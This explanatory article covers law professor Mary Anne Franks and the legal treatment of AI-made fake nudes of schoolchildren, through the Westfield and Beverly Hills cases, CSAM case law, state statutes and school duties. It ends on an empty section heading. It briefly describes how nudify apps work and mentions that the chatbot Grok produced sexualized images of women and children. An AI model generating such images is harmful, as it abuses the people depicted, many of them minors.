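# Mary Anne Franks on AI "nudify" images of minors and school deepfake cases

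## Franks and the school cases of 2023 and 2024

Mary Anne Franks, an American law professor at George Washington University, has spent more than a decade trying to make it a crime to share someone's nude or sexual images without their consent. She leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US nonprofit that campaigns for laws against image-based sexual abuse. Since late 2023 she has also commented on a newer form of the problem, in which students use artificial intelligence to make fake nudes of their classmates. Two early cases, at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, and a middle school in Beverly Hills, California, drew national attention.

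Different laws apply to deepfakes, nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. NCII is nude or sexual imagery, real or fake, shared without the consent of the person in it. CSAM is sexually explicit imagery of a person under 18, which most US statutes still call "child pornography."

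### Franks and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative

CCRI grew out of a complaint by Holly Jacobs, a graduate student in Florida who discovered in 2012 that a former partner had put intimate photos of her on pornographic websites and sent them to her family and to the students she taught. Lawyers and police told her that this was not against the law. She found an article on online abuse by Franks, who then taught at the University of Miami, and took a binder documenting the harassment to Franks's office. Franks told the law firm Nixon Peabody in an interview published in February 2026 that Jacobs said that if the conduct was legal, it should not be, and that she wanted Franks's help in changing that.

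Jacobs had already started a campaign called End Revenge Porn in August 2012, according to the University of Miami's *Cyber Civil Rights Initiative Joins Miami Law* (2015). Franks introduced her to Danielle Citron, another law professor, and the campaign became CCRI the following year. They took the name from an essay in which Citron argued that equality needed defending online as it had in the workplace. They planned to work on the law, the policies of technology companies, and public attitudes.

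Franks had never drafted legislation. In 2013 she wrote a model criminal statute anyway and posted it on a legal blog, where the reception was hostile. Readers told her that she hated free speech and wanted to protect women who had made bad choices, she recalled in UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a conversation for the group's tenth anniversary. She refined the text but kept its premise, that the First Amendment does not necessarily protect such disclosures and that lawmakers could build on existing privacy law. (She teaches both First Amendment law and criminal law, and has written two books critical of how Americans think about free speech.)

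The laws then spread quickly. Franks's *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (2016, later updated) reports that only three states criminalized the unauthorized disclosure of sexually explicit images of adults before 2013, but thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C., did by July 2017. All fifty states now have criminal penalties. Her George Washington University Law School faculty page, *Mary Anne Franks*, describes the model statute as the template for several of the state laws. The page is not an independent source, and it doesn't establish how many legislatures would have acted without her. Congress followed in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing NCII a federal crime and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request.

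Two issues from those early years bear on the school cases. One is the phrase "revenge porn," which Franks and Citron disliked partly because it assumes a grudge, when many of the people who spread these images have nothing against the person in them. The other is the distinction everyone drew between adults and children. Technology companies told CCRI that they were too busy with CSAM, which they regarded as the serious problem, to deal with images of grown women. A fake nude of a 14-year-old girl doesn't fit that distinction easily, because she is a child but the body in the picture is not hers, and the person who made it is usually a child too, such as a boy in her class.

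CCRI prefers the term "digital forgery" to "deepfake," which comes from the username of a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos in 2017. The group proposed its term in 2019 for a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person, and the Take It Down Act now uses it. In the *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024), prepared for a House subcommittee, Franks described the harm of such forgeries as "virtually indistinguishable" from that of real images. She wrote that the motives of the people who make them include money, feelings of rejection and "the misguided admiration of their peers."

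### What a nudify app does

A nudify app is an app, website or bot that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person, such as a prom picture from a classmate's Instagram account, into a realistic fake nude. Rijul Gupta, whose company Deep Media detects AI-generated content, explained the method in the Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills middle school rocked by AI-generated nude images of students*. The software removes the pixels that represent clothing and fills the gap with an approximation of the body underneath, a technique known as inpainting. Other tools paste the target's face onto someone else's nude body. The process takes seconds on a phone and requires no skill. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley and CCRI board member, told Axios for *Teens exploited by fake nudes illustrate threat of unregulated AI* (2023) that a deepfake once required hundreds of thousands of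 images of a person and now requires one, and that some tools do not ask for a phone number. Large AI companies try to stop their image generators from producing pornography, but Gupta said developers of undress apps start from open-source models, which they can customize as they like. A year after boys used one such tool on girls in southern Spain, Fortune (2024) found it still online, advertised as able to "undress any photo." CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* warned parents about such apps in August 2026.

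### Westfield High School

Westfield is an affluent suburb of New York City. The most detailed account of how the images were made is in a lawsuit that one girl and her family later brought against a male classmate and his parents. Singer (2024) summarized the court papers in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools*, a New York Times article. According to the court papers, the boy asked to connect with the girl, then 15, on her private Instagram account in the summer of 2023, and she accepted. The suit alleges that he copied photos of her and several other girls from social media, used an AI app to make explicit and "fully identifiable" images of them, and shared these with schoolmates in a Snapchat group. The timing, at least, matches what a school spokesperson told Hadero (2023) for *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections*, an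 Associated Press report.

The girls did not find out until the fall. On Monday, October 16, sophomore boys were whispering among themselves and acting "weird," one mother told The Wall Street Journal in *Fake Nudes of Real Students Cause an Uproar* (2023). On October 20, one of the boys told some of the girls why, and girls reported it to the school. The principal, Mary Asfendis, emailed parents the same day about "a very serious incident" and said she believed the images were gone and no longer circulating.

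The parents who spoke to the Journal had not seen the images, and neither had their daughters or, according to a person familiar with the investigation, the police. The district would not say whether its own staff had looked at them. Several girls knew they were in the pictures only because administrators told them boys had recognized them. This probably explains why the number of victims has never been clear. Yané (2023), reporting for the local channel News 12 in *Officials*, said that seven victims had been identified and that one of the girls estimated the total might be over 30. The next day, on New York television, Johnson (2023) stated "at least 30" as fact in *Call for action at Westfield High School*. The district declined to give any number.

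That girl was Francesca Mani, who was 14. She and her mother, Dorota Mani, became the public face of the case, and much of what the public knows about the school's response comes from them. Francesca told Singer that the school called her and the other girls to the office by name over the intercom, while staff quietly took some of the boys aside. Her mother repeated this under oath in March 2024, at the hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024). She added that the vice principal had refused Francesca's request to have a counselor present, and that the district's code of conduct still mentioned pagers and Walkmans but not AI. The district says it immediately opened an investigation and notified the police, and that it offered the sophomore class group counseling.

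The only account of the punishment comes from Dorota Mani. She told Singer that, according to administrators, the school had suspended the boy accused of making the images for one or two days. To the House subcommittee she described "a mere 1-day suspension for only one boy." The district has declined to discuss discipline, citing student confidentiality. In a written statement to the Senate that November, Mani (2024) said that the perpetrators were still attending classes and playing sports for the school, and that the school repeatedly used the lack of state and federal laws as an excuse. In a local Facebook group, some parents wanted harsh punishment, while others thought the incident was a youthful mistake that people should forgive.

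Francesca Mani has said that she cried at first and then decided to be angry. Her mother says the change came within minutes, when Francesca left the office and saw a group of boys in the hallway laughing at girls who were upset. Within about two weeks, the Manis had hosted the mayor, a state senator, three town council members and a school board member at their house to discuss the case. They set up a website and a charity for victims and began lobbying in the state capital and in Washington. TAPinto's *Westfield Teen Attends State of the Union Address* (2024) reported that Francesca attended the address in March 2024 as the guest of her congressman, Tom Kean Jr.

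When the campaign began, a bill against deepfake pornography had already sat in the legislature for months. State Senator Kristin Corrado had introduced it earlier in 2023, before anyone outside the school had heard of the images. She told Hadero that the attention to Westfield had improved the bill's chances. New Jersey got its deepfake law in April 2025, with both civil and criminal penalties, according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation. Hadero's article also cited Franks as an expert, who said that New Jersey's existing law on the sexual exploitation of minors might already apply.

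### Beverly Vista Middle School

The second case, at Beverly Vista in Beverly Hills, moved much faster. The school has about 750 students and is the only one in its district for sixth to eighth grades. Fox 11's *AI-generated nude photos of students circulate at middle school in Beverly Hills* quoted a district email saying that on a Wednesday in late February 2024, students told administrators that other students had been making and sharing AI-generated images. The images put real students' faces on artificial nude bodies.

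Administrators called the police. They also wrote to every parent and staff member in the district and to all its middle and high school students, under the subject line "Appalling Misuse of Artificial Intelligence." They asked for information and warned that any student who made, shared or possessed such images could face discipline up to a recommendation for expulsion. The following Monday, the principal, Kelly Skon, talked with almost all the school's students. Her advice included keeping their social media accounts private. That might not have helped much in Westfield, where, according to the lawsuit, the boy asked for access.

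On March 6 the school board voted in a closed session to expel five students. The next day the superintendent, Michael Bregy, announced that the district had finished its part of the matter. KFI AM 640's *BH School Officials Say 16 Students Victimized by AI-Generated Nude Photos* reported 16 victims and five "egregiously involved" students, all in eighth grade. Bregy wrote that children are still learning and that mistakes are part of growing up, but that "accountability is essential." The police investigation was still open.

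The five students whom the board expelled were probably the ones who made the images, since both groups numbered five. The Beverly Press (2024) reported that they were the same students, but the district has not confirmed it. Officials told Singer that California's education code did not allow them to say.

Within five months, Westfield had, by a mother's account, suspended one boy for a day or two, and Beverly Hills had expelled five children of 13 or 14 for what looks like much the same conduct. Dorota Mani made the comparison before the House subcommittee on March 12, six days after the Beverly Hills vote, and praised Bregy for his openness and speed. The comparison is tentative because neither district has published what each student did, and Westfield has never given its own account of the discipline.

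Franks did not testify that day, but a member of Congress placed her written statement in the hearing record. In it, she cited an NBC News report on Beverly Vista as evidence that anyone can now obtain sexually explicit fakes of the people around them, including children.

Her comments on cases like these address whether existing law already covers a fake nude of a real child, and what should happen to the students who make one. They also address what schools should do and what the law should require of the companies that build the tools and host the images.

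## Does the law cover a fake nude of a child?

Franks gave a different, tentative answer for each of the two states. She told the Associated Press in late 2023 that New Jersey's law on the sexual exploitation of minors might already apply to the Westfield case, but that an adult in the same position would not have that protection, according to WHYY's reprint of the story, *Teen girls are being victimized by deepfake nudes*. Other experts, whom ABC News did not name, were more certain. They said that New Jersey's strict laws on sexually explicit depictions of minors include fake images, according to *Teen and mother speak out after alleged AI-generated photos* (Yeo, 2023).

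Franks was more doubtful about the Beverly Hills case. In NBC News' *A Beverly Hills middle school is investigating students sharing AI-made nude photos*, she said that, based on what was then public, California's laws still did not clearly prohibit what had happened there. The article explains, without attributing the explanation to her, that not every nude depiction of a child is legally pornographic, and that nobody had described these pictures in enough detail to tell whether they were.

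Franks also thought the families might be able to sue. Since 2020, California has let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes seek damages from the people who make and distribute them, up to $150,000 if they acted with malice. But victims always struggle to identify the perpetrators, get legal help "and then actually pursue the case," she said. NBC could not determine whether anyone had won damages under the law.

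A few months earlier, Franks had discussed deepfake laws in NBC News' survey of state legislation, *For teen girls victimized by ‘deepfake’ nude photos*. At least ten states had passed such laws by then. She called them a patchwork and "all over the place," noted that their constitutionality was in question, and pointed out that criminal charges would be difficult anyway when the perpetrators were minors. News outlets also disagreed about New York's law. NBC listed the state among those that allowed only civil suits, while the Associated Press, weeks later, listed it among those that had made such images a crime that year.

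### When a nude image of a child is illegal

Pornography showing adults is legal in the United States unless it falls into the narrow category of obscenity. But in New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when they are not obscene, because producing them harms the child and circulating them prolongs the harm. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1831* (2024), an analysis of a bill on AI-made images, sets out this line of cases.

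Ferber did not make every nude picture of a child illegal. Parents photograph babies in the bath, and medical textbooks contain pictures of naked children. Federal law therefore requires that the image show "sexually explicit conduct," a list of sex acts that ends with the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. To decide what is lascivious, judges commonly use six factors from United States v. Dost, a 1986 federal case in California:

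- whether the picture focuses on the genitals or pubic area
- whether the setting is sexually suggestive
- whether the pose or clothing is unnatural for a child of that age
- whether the child is partly or fully nude
- whether the picture suggests coyness or a willingness to have sex
- whether its maker designed it to arouse the viewer

A picture need not meet all six.

Images from nudify apps can be hard to judge under this test. The apps can leave the pose and background alone, so a girl photographed smiling with her friends before the prom appears naked in the same scene. The nudity counts toward lasciviousness, while the pose and setting count against it. The purpose also counts toward it, and is hard to deny when an app's own description invites users to "strip your dream girl naked," as the one the Westfield boy allegedly used did, according to *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image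 Manipulation* (Moen, 2024). If the image shows only her breasts, it falls outside the federal list. In March 2024 the FBI warned that it is illegal to distribute realistic AI-generated images of identifiable minors "engaging in sexually explicit conduct," as Singer reported, but that doesn't settle whether the prom image is illegal.

Because the images are fake, there is a separate doubt about whether the law covers them. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. The Court rejected the government's arguments that such images whet pedophiles' appetites and that better technology would make it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. It reasoned that a wholly virtual image records no crime and that its circulation does no continuing harm to a victim.

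But the justices did not rule on "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent photo of a real child to make the child appear sexually active. Nobody had challenged that part of the law. The Court remarked in passing that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the material in Ferber.

Several lower federal courts have followed the remark. In United States v. Bach (2005), an appeals court denied First Amendment protection to a picture that combined a known child's face with another child's naked body in a lascivious pose. In United States v. Hotaling, a district court in New York held that the government may punish morphed images of an identifiable minor even though nobody filmed any sexual conduct. Federal law also defines child pornography to include an image modified so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually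 explicit conduct. The main uncertainty about a classmate's fake nude under federal law is therefore whether it is explicit enough, and the fact that it is fake matters less because it depicts a real girl.

### The same image in New Jersey

Suppose a boy uploads a 14-year-old classmate's prom photo to a nudify app and posts the resulting full-length nude to a Snapchat group of other boys. In the fall of 2023, New Jersey's child endangerment statute already made it a crime to distribute an "item depicting the sexual exploitation or abuse of a child." The definition on the legal information site WomensLaw includes photographs, digital images and "any other reproduction or reconstruction" that depicts a child engaging in or simulating a prohibited sexual act, or that portrays a child in a sexually suggestive manner.

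The prohibited acts include nudity, if the image depicts it for the viewer's sexual stimulation or gratification. This fits the prom photo much better than the federal test does, because prosecutors would not need to find anything suggestive in the girl's pose. The phrase "reproduction or reconstruction" also looks broad enough to cover a doctored photo. Franks's view that the law might already apply was, if anything, cautious. The weak point is that the naked body isn't the girl's, so a defense lawyer could argue that no child had engaged in a prohibited act.

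The "sexually suggestive" wording is less secure. The legislature added it effective February 2018, according to a 2025 opinion published by New Jersey Courts. In State v. Higginbotham, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) held the widest part of the phrase's definition unconstitutionally overbroad. *N.J.S. 2C:24-4* (2024), a draft report on the phrase, quotes that part, which covered any depiction of a child for sexual stimulation that lacked serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

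Nobody was charged over Westfield, and accounts of the reason differ. According to WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime*, Francesca Mani said in 2025 that she was told there were no laws against such media. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) reported that the mayor and the police chief instead blamed the evidence. They said that courts would not admit interviews school administrators had conducted without a parent or lawyer present, and that a criminal case needed cooperation from victims and witnesses. A victim's lawsuit, which is hostile to the police, attributes much the same explanation to them, adding that the accused boy and potential witnesses would not talk or hand over their devices.

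That points more to a failed investigation than to a gap in the law, though the two may be connected. State Senator Jon Bramnick told NBC that law enforcement had worried the incident would amount only to a "cyber-type harassment claim." Police who expect a low-level charge may not push hard for a search warrant.

New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40*, the state's 2025 deepfake law, makes it a third-degree crime to make or share deceptive media for the purpose of attempting or furthering another crime or offense. Those it lists include child endangerment, harassment and cyber-harassment. Anyone who then knowingly or recklessly passes the media on commits a fourth-degree crime. The law does not make it a crime in itself to make or distribute AI-generated intimate images without consent, although New Jersey 101.5 reported that doing so is now illegal in the state.

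For the prom photo, this law does more to increase the punishment than to expand what is illegal. If the child endangerment statute already covered the image, prosecutors can now bring a second charge, with a fine of up to $30,000 and a mandatory consecutive sentence. If it did not, they have to prove that the boy meant to harass someone or commit some other offense. The law changes more for adults, whom Franks had described as unprotected, because harassment is a crime whatever the victim's age. Victims of any age can also sue for at least $1,000 per knowing or reckless violation, without waiting for a conviction.

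New Jersey legislators don't seem to consider the matter settled. A bill expressly covering computer-generated and manipulated images of children passed the Assembly 80–0 in June 2025 but never became law, according to FastDemocracy's *A 5004* (2024). Its successor passed the Assembly in March 2026 and was back in committee by May, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A2312* (2026).

### The same image in California

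The boy would have had a better defense in Beverly Hills in February 2024. California defined sexual conduct to include exhibition of the genitals, or of the pubic or rectal area, for the viewer's sexual stimulation. A full nude from an undressing app might meet that definition, while a topless one probably would not. But the statutes also required that the image show a person under 18 "personally" engaging in the conduct or simulating it. In People v. Gerber (2011), a state appeals court concluded that a real child must have taken part. The court found morphed images morally repugnant but held that the First Amendment protected their possession, because making them does not necessarily involve sexually exploiting a child.

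NBC's article does not mention Gerber, and nothing shows that Franks had it in mind. But Gerber supports her doubt more strongly than the reason the article gave, because it would have protected the boy no matter how explicit the picture was.

The Ventura County District Attorney, who co-sponsored the 2024 bill, told legislators that existing law already prohibited such material when it depicted an identifiable child, and that the bill would only clarify this. The bill's author said that officers had found people with AI-generated material but the state could not prosecute them. Both statements can be true if those cases involved invented children, but the district attorney's position is hard to reconcile with Gerber.

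The bill became law that September. AGORA's *California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that the bill added "digitally altered or artificial-intelligence-generated matter" to the statutes on distribution and possession. If the image depicts a real minor, prosecutors don't have to prove that it is obscene. Distributing it to another minor is automatically a felony, but distributing it to an adult can be punished with only a fine on a first offense. This is odd for school cases, where the recipients are nearly always under 18.

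The act also contains a legislative finding that the First Amendment does not protect CSAM that incorporates an image of a real child "in any manner." This effectively rejects Gerber, but a legislature can't overrule a court on the Constitution, and the word "personally" is still in the provisions that apply to real children. A companion act may be more useful to prosecutors because it omits that word. The wording in AGORA's *California SB 1381* (2024) covers anyone who knowingly develops, duplicates, prints or exchanges AI-generated matter depicting a minor "engaged in an act of sexual conduct."

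In 2026, therefore, the text of California law covers the full nude the boy made if prosecutors can show that its purpose was sexual stimulation, though he could still bring a constitutional challenge. For a topless image, prosecutors could use another 2024 statute, Senate Bill 926, which made it a misdemeanor to create and distribute a realistic fake of an identifiable person's intimate body parts in a way that causes serious emotional distress. Publishing either image may also violate the Take It Down Act.

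Many other states have extended their CSAM laws in the same way, according to The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren't keeping up* (2025). Those laws tend to carry severe penalties because legislators generally wrote them for adults who trade in abuse. Louisiana's minimum sentence is five years in jail, whatever the offender's age.

### The case against new laws

Civil liberties groups doubted that all this legislation was necessary or safe. Joe Johnson, an attorney for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of New Jersey, told the Associated Press in 2023 that existing cyber-harassment laws could address some concerns about abusive deepfakes, and that any new bill needed wide consultation to avoid being overbroad. The national ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Media Coalition, which works for trade groups of publishers and film studios, also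 urged caution on First Amendment grounds.

Johnson's phrase "some concerns" seems right. The police evidently had the same offense in mind when they spoke to Bramnick. But New Jersey's cyber-harassment law requires a purpose to harass, and boys who share pictures in a private group may want to impress each other and may not want the girls to find out. Franks made a similar objection to the phrase "revenge porn" a decade earlier, and it also applies to the 2025 deepfake law whenever prosecutors have to rely on harassment as the underlying offense. In *Better Than Revenge*, a comparison of New Jersey and New York, law student Stonefelt (2026) argues that both states still protect victims of AI-generated explicit images inadequately, even though New Jersey enacted the country's first NCII statute in 2004.

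The overbreadth objection has more force, but not against fake nudes of real children. ACLU California Action opposed AB 1831 and said the draft would have banned two kinds of non-obscene material, AI images that neither depict a real child nor derive from pictures of one, and images of adults who look younger than 18. A fake nude of a classmate fits neither category. The enacted version also answers much of the complaint by requiring proof of obscenity when an image only appears to show a minor. StateScoop's *New Jersey passes law criminalizing deepfakes* reported that the state's governor sent the bill back in March 2025 for changes that would limit constitutional challenges, so officials there took the risk seriously too.

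### The Westfield lawsuit

The Westfield lawsuit tested Franks's doubts about civil suits. The girl, who is not Francesca Mani, filed it in federal court in February 2024 under the name Jane Doe. Two of the obstacles Franks listed proved manageable. Identifying a defendant was easy because, according to the complaint, the boy's father had phoned the girl's mother about his son's actions on the day the school told the families. The girl also found experienced lawyers, including Shane Vogt, who had represented the wrestler Hulk Hogan against the website Gawker.

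She sued under several existing laws. Connell Foley's *Karen Randall Quoted in NJLJ Story Concerning "Deepfake" Porn* (2024) lists a federal statute that lets people recover $150,000 when someone discloses an intimate image of them without consent, another that lets victims of child pornography sue, a New Jersey statute, and several torts. None of the statutes mentioned AI-made images, and the law firm presented the suit as a test of whether deepfake victims could recover damages at all. The complaint described the pictures as showing "identifiable minors, seemingly posing nude in a sexually explicit manner," which closely follows the wording of the federal definition.

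Within about two weeks of the suit, a judge temporarily barred the boy from viewing or sharing the images and from deleting anything on his phone or computer. Doe said the police had never gained access to the devices or made sure the images were gone.

The case then slowed down. In October 2025, Vogt told Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, that existing law, particularly federal law, did cover the images and that officials who said otherwise were wrong. As her lawyer, he would be expected to say so. The child pornography claim fit the facts best, but Vogt said that relying on those statutes leads people to invoke their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, and then "it becomes extremely difficult to get information out of anybody."

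In December 2024 an accused boy opposed Doe's attempt to add his parents and a second family to the case, according to Law360's *AI Deepfake Teen Victim Seeks ‘Novel’ Parental Duty, Defendant Says* (2024). He argued she was using New Jersey law in unintended ways and inventing a duty for parents to answer for everything their children do with technology. Press coverage has reported no judgment or settlement since, and no ruling on whether the statutes she relied on cover a synthetic nude. By October 2025 Doe had filed a second suit, against the company behind the app.

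## What should happen to the students, and what schools should do

Franks said in WIRED's *Florida Middle Schoolers Arrested for Allegedly Creating Deepfake Nudes of Classmates* (2024) that sharing fake nudes of people without their consent should be a crime, but that offenders, especially children, should not go to jail for it. She thinks a criminal law deters people. She said she thought first of how young the victims were, but questioned whether "throwing the book at kids" would be effective.

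### The Miami arrests

In December 2023, administrators at Pinecrest Cove Academy in Miami heard that two boys, aged 13 and 14, had used an AI app to make nude images of classmates who were 12 or 13. The school suspended the boys for 10 days. Several parents wanted them expelled, and one mother said the girls felt uncomfortable walking the same hallways as the boys. Police arrested both boys on December 22. According to the arrest reports, the boys had shared the pictures with each other.

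The boys faced third-degree felony charges, the same level as grand theft auto, under a 2022 Florida law against sharing "any altered sexual depiction" of a person without consent. These appear to be the first publicly known arrests over AI-made nudes of classmates.

Franks found it "really strange" that Florida punished sharing a fake more heavily than sharing a genuine photo, which was only a misdemeanor under the state's older law on real intimate images. Her objection is strongest when the victim is an adult, because someone who shares a real nude of a 13-year-old can also face child pornography charges, which are usually felonies. Stephanie Cagnet Myron, a Florida lawyer who represents victims, told WIRED that such charges were possible for the fakes too, and that prosecutors had probably avoided them because of the boys' ages.

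### Would a criminal penalty deter teenagers?

Franks and CCRI cite a 2017 survey as their evidence. In Mithani's *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block* (2025), Franks says the group has always pushed for criminal penalties because of the survey's findings on deterrence. Those findings can't be the whole explanation, because she posted her model statute in 2013.

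Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) recruited 3,044 adults through Facebook advertisements for their *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*. Of these, 159 (about 5%) admitted that they had knowingly shared a sexually explicit image of someone without consent. The researchers asked them what might have stopped them and let them choose as many answers as they liked. The table shows some of their answers.

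| What might have stopped them | Number, of 159 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Having to register as a sex offender | 96 | 60% |
| Possible imprisonment | 88 | 55% |
| Possibly being sued | 74 | 47% |
| A possible fine | 72 | 45% |
| Knowing it was a minor offense in their state | 71 | 45% |
| Taking more time to think | 66 | 42% |
| Knowing how much it would hurt the person | 64 | 40% |
| Nothing | 20 | 13% |

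Taken at face value, the answers fit Franks's position fairly well. Only 16 more people named prison as a deterrent than named a fine, so a law without jail would keep most of its deterrent effect. Knowing how much the victim would suffer ranked close behind a fine, which also supports education.

But the answers are weak evidence about penalties of any kind. Respondents were guessing, perhaps years later, how they would have reacted to something that didn't happen. They had all already shared an image, so the survey could not include anyone the law had deterred. Eaton and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent American adults. CCRI also ran the survey, and Jacobs had started the campaign that became CCRI. Ruvalcaba and Eaton (2019) published results from the same survey in a peer-reviewed journal and thanked Franks for her support. *Nonconsensual Pornography Among U.S. Adults*,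 their article, is about how common the abuse is and how it relates to victims' health, however, rather than about penalties.

The survey is even less informative about teenagers, because the researchers excluded anyone under 18. People aged 18 to 25 had the highest rate of sharing, at 8.2%. Some of them may have done it while still at school, since the question covered their whole lives, but the summary report does not give their age at the time. The survey also didn't cover AI fakes. The finding most likely to apply to a Snapchat group of sophomore boys is that 79% of those who had shared an image said they were just sharing it with friends and didn't intend to hurt the person.

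The threat of punishment also deters only people who know about it. Mithani points out that most teenagers do not keep up with criminal codes. But a survey cited by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn found that a large majority of minors recognized that making deepfake nudes of other minors is illegal. According to Education Week (2025), the child-safety nonprofit Thorn found that 2% of the young people it surveyed had made deepfake images. They may not have known it was illegal, or they may have known and done it anyway.

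### Counseling or charges

Pfefferkorn (2025), by contrast, recommends in the policy brief *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that states put behavioral interventions ahead of punishment when the offender is a child. The brief draws on 52 interviews with police officers, staff at online platforms, state legislators and others, and on documents from four school districts. Several interviewees stressed that teenagers cannot fully grasp the harm they do and that what happens on a screen can seem less real to them. Children may also assume that an app is legal because they found it in an app store. Pfefferkorn adds that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries do.

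Some of the people she interviewed disagreed, rejecting the idea that these were just kids making bad decisions and calling for prosecution. Legislators who had sponsored new legislation on AI-made CSAM were also divided, and some conceded that they had not really had child offenders in mind when they wrote the laws.

The brief does not test whether counseling prevents repeat offenses, so its main recommendation is no better proven than CCRI's claim about deterrence. Some support for counseling comes from *Nonconsensual Distribution of Intimate Images*, for which Said and McNealey surveyed 713 young adults. They found that sharing intimate images without consent was strongly related to having been a victim of the same act and to having received unsolicited intimate images. If the same is true of schoolchildren, some offenders need help as well as punishment.

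Franks and Pfefferkorn both oppose treating a 13-year-old like an adult, and Franks told Mithani that young offenders call for more than the threat of jail. They seem to differ on how much criminal law should be involved. One practical reason to keep the offense, even if it deters nobody, is that police investigating a crime can sometimes search a private phone or demand records from Snapchat, which a school can't do.

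Severe laws can also leave offenders with no consequences. Lindsay Hawthorne, of the nonprofit Enough Abuse, told Mithani that if the only penalties available are designed for adults, prosecutors will mostly decline to bring charges, which wastes a chance to teach the offender something. One officer in the Stanford interviews said that his county attorney was reluctant to charge minors who distributed nudes. Hawthorne also warned that when charging is left to prosecutors' discretion, Black, brown and LGBTQ+ teenagers are likely to be charged more often.

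Louisiana's law, with its five-year minimum, is the clearest example of this problem, although Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who studies deepfakes, told Mithani that courts generally take a young offender's age into account. The first person charged under the state's 2023 deepfake law was a 32-year-old man, according to Tech Policy Press. Still, authorities in Lafourche Parish charged a boy in 2025 over fake nudes of girls at a middle school, so a harsh law does not always stop authorities from charging minors.

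South Carolina's 2025 law on AI-generated CSAM sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends behavioral health counseling. Massachusetts directs adolescents who break its law to an education program about the law and the effects of sexting. Nobody has yet shown that either program works. Franks does not comment on either state in Mithani's article, but both come much closer than Louisiana to what she describes, because they keep the conduct illegal but usually respond with something other than jail.

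Pennsylvania gives Hawthorne's argument some support, because in one case the authorities had a lesser charge available and the case went ahead. After boys at a middle school in the Council Rock district made fakes of 11 girls in 2025, the police charged two of them with an offense written for minors who spread sexual material. Parents said a court found both delinquent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*. But elsewhere in the state, a boy at Radnor High School faced a harassment charge, and two boys from Lancaster Country Day School faced charges that included sexual abuse of children. The Lancaster case involved far more images, which may explain much of the difference.

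### What to teach

Franks advises schools to keep to principles that predate the technology. "We should just stick to the things that we know," she told Mithani, and named consent, autonomy, agency and safety. She compared shaming and scaring students about sexting to abstinence-only sex education. She said these tactics don't prevent abuse and can discourage children from asking adults for help when someone is exploiting them. She thinks parents can begin much earlier, by giving children a say over their own images whenever a parent takes a picture of them.

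This conflicts with her faith in deterrence less than it might seem to. Students have to know about a criminal law to be deterred by it, but a school can warn the boy who might use a nudify app without lecturing on the dangers of sexting. Such a lecture is aimed at the girl who might send a picture, and it teaches her that she will be in trouble if it gets out.

Pfefferkorn raised a different worry, that telling students about the apps might lead some to try one. By early 2026 she had moved toward telling them, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of women and children and the news had spread widely. She asked The Philadelphia Inquirer whether this was "a secret we can keep from children."

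Lessons could address the mistaken belief that deepfakes cause no harm. In Thorn's survey, 9% of young people held this belief, mainly because the images aren't real. But Franks's approach to teaching, like Pfefferkorn's counseling, is untested for this problem, and researchers don't know how many American schools teach students about online exploitation.

### Reporting and Title IX

Every state makes teachers mandated reporters, who must tell the authorities when they suspect child sexual abuse. It is often unclear whether a fake nude counts as abuse. As Pfefferkorn explains, sexual abuse includes using a child to produce CSAM, but a boy who runs a girl's photo through an app doesn't involve her in making the image. Pfefferkorn wants states to settle the question in their statutes and schools to train their staff in the meantime.

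Title IX, the federal ban on sex discrimination in education, applies to schools that take federal money and covers sexual harassment between students. In April 2024 the Education Department issued a rule that expressly covered intimate images altered or generated by AI, as Government Technology's *Policies Needed to Curb Deepfake Sexual Harassment* reported. A federal court in Kentucky struck the rule down in January 2025, and the department went back to its 2020 rules, which don't mention AI. Much of the advice still in circulation dates from 2024, before the ruling.

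Under the 2020 rules, harassment by a classmate generally counts if it is so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies the victim equal access to education. A school must respond once any employee knows about it, and must offer the victim support even if she files no complaint. A formal investigation requires a complaint, which the victim, her parents or the school's Title IX coordinator can sign. The rules cover only the school's own programs and activities, so a district can argue that a fake made at home falls outside them, though that argument is harder to make once students share the pictures at school.

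Under federal guidance from July 2026, schools must investigate sexual misconduct themselves even if they have reported it to the police, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The guidance is part of a U.S. Department of Education campaign against adults who abuse students, so it is uncertain how strictly the department would enforce this requirement when the accused is a 14-year-old who used a "nudify" app.

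Franks does not appear to have commented publicly on either duty in connection with these cases.

### Issaquah, Lancaster and Radnor

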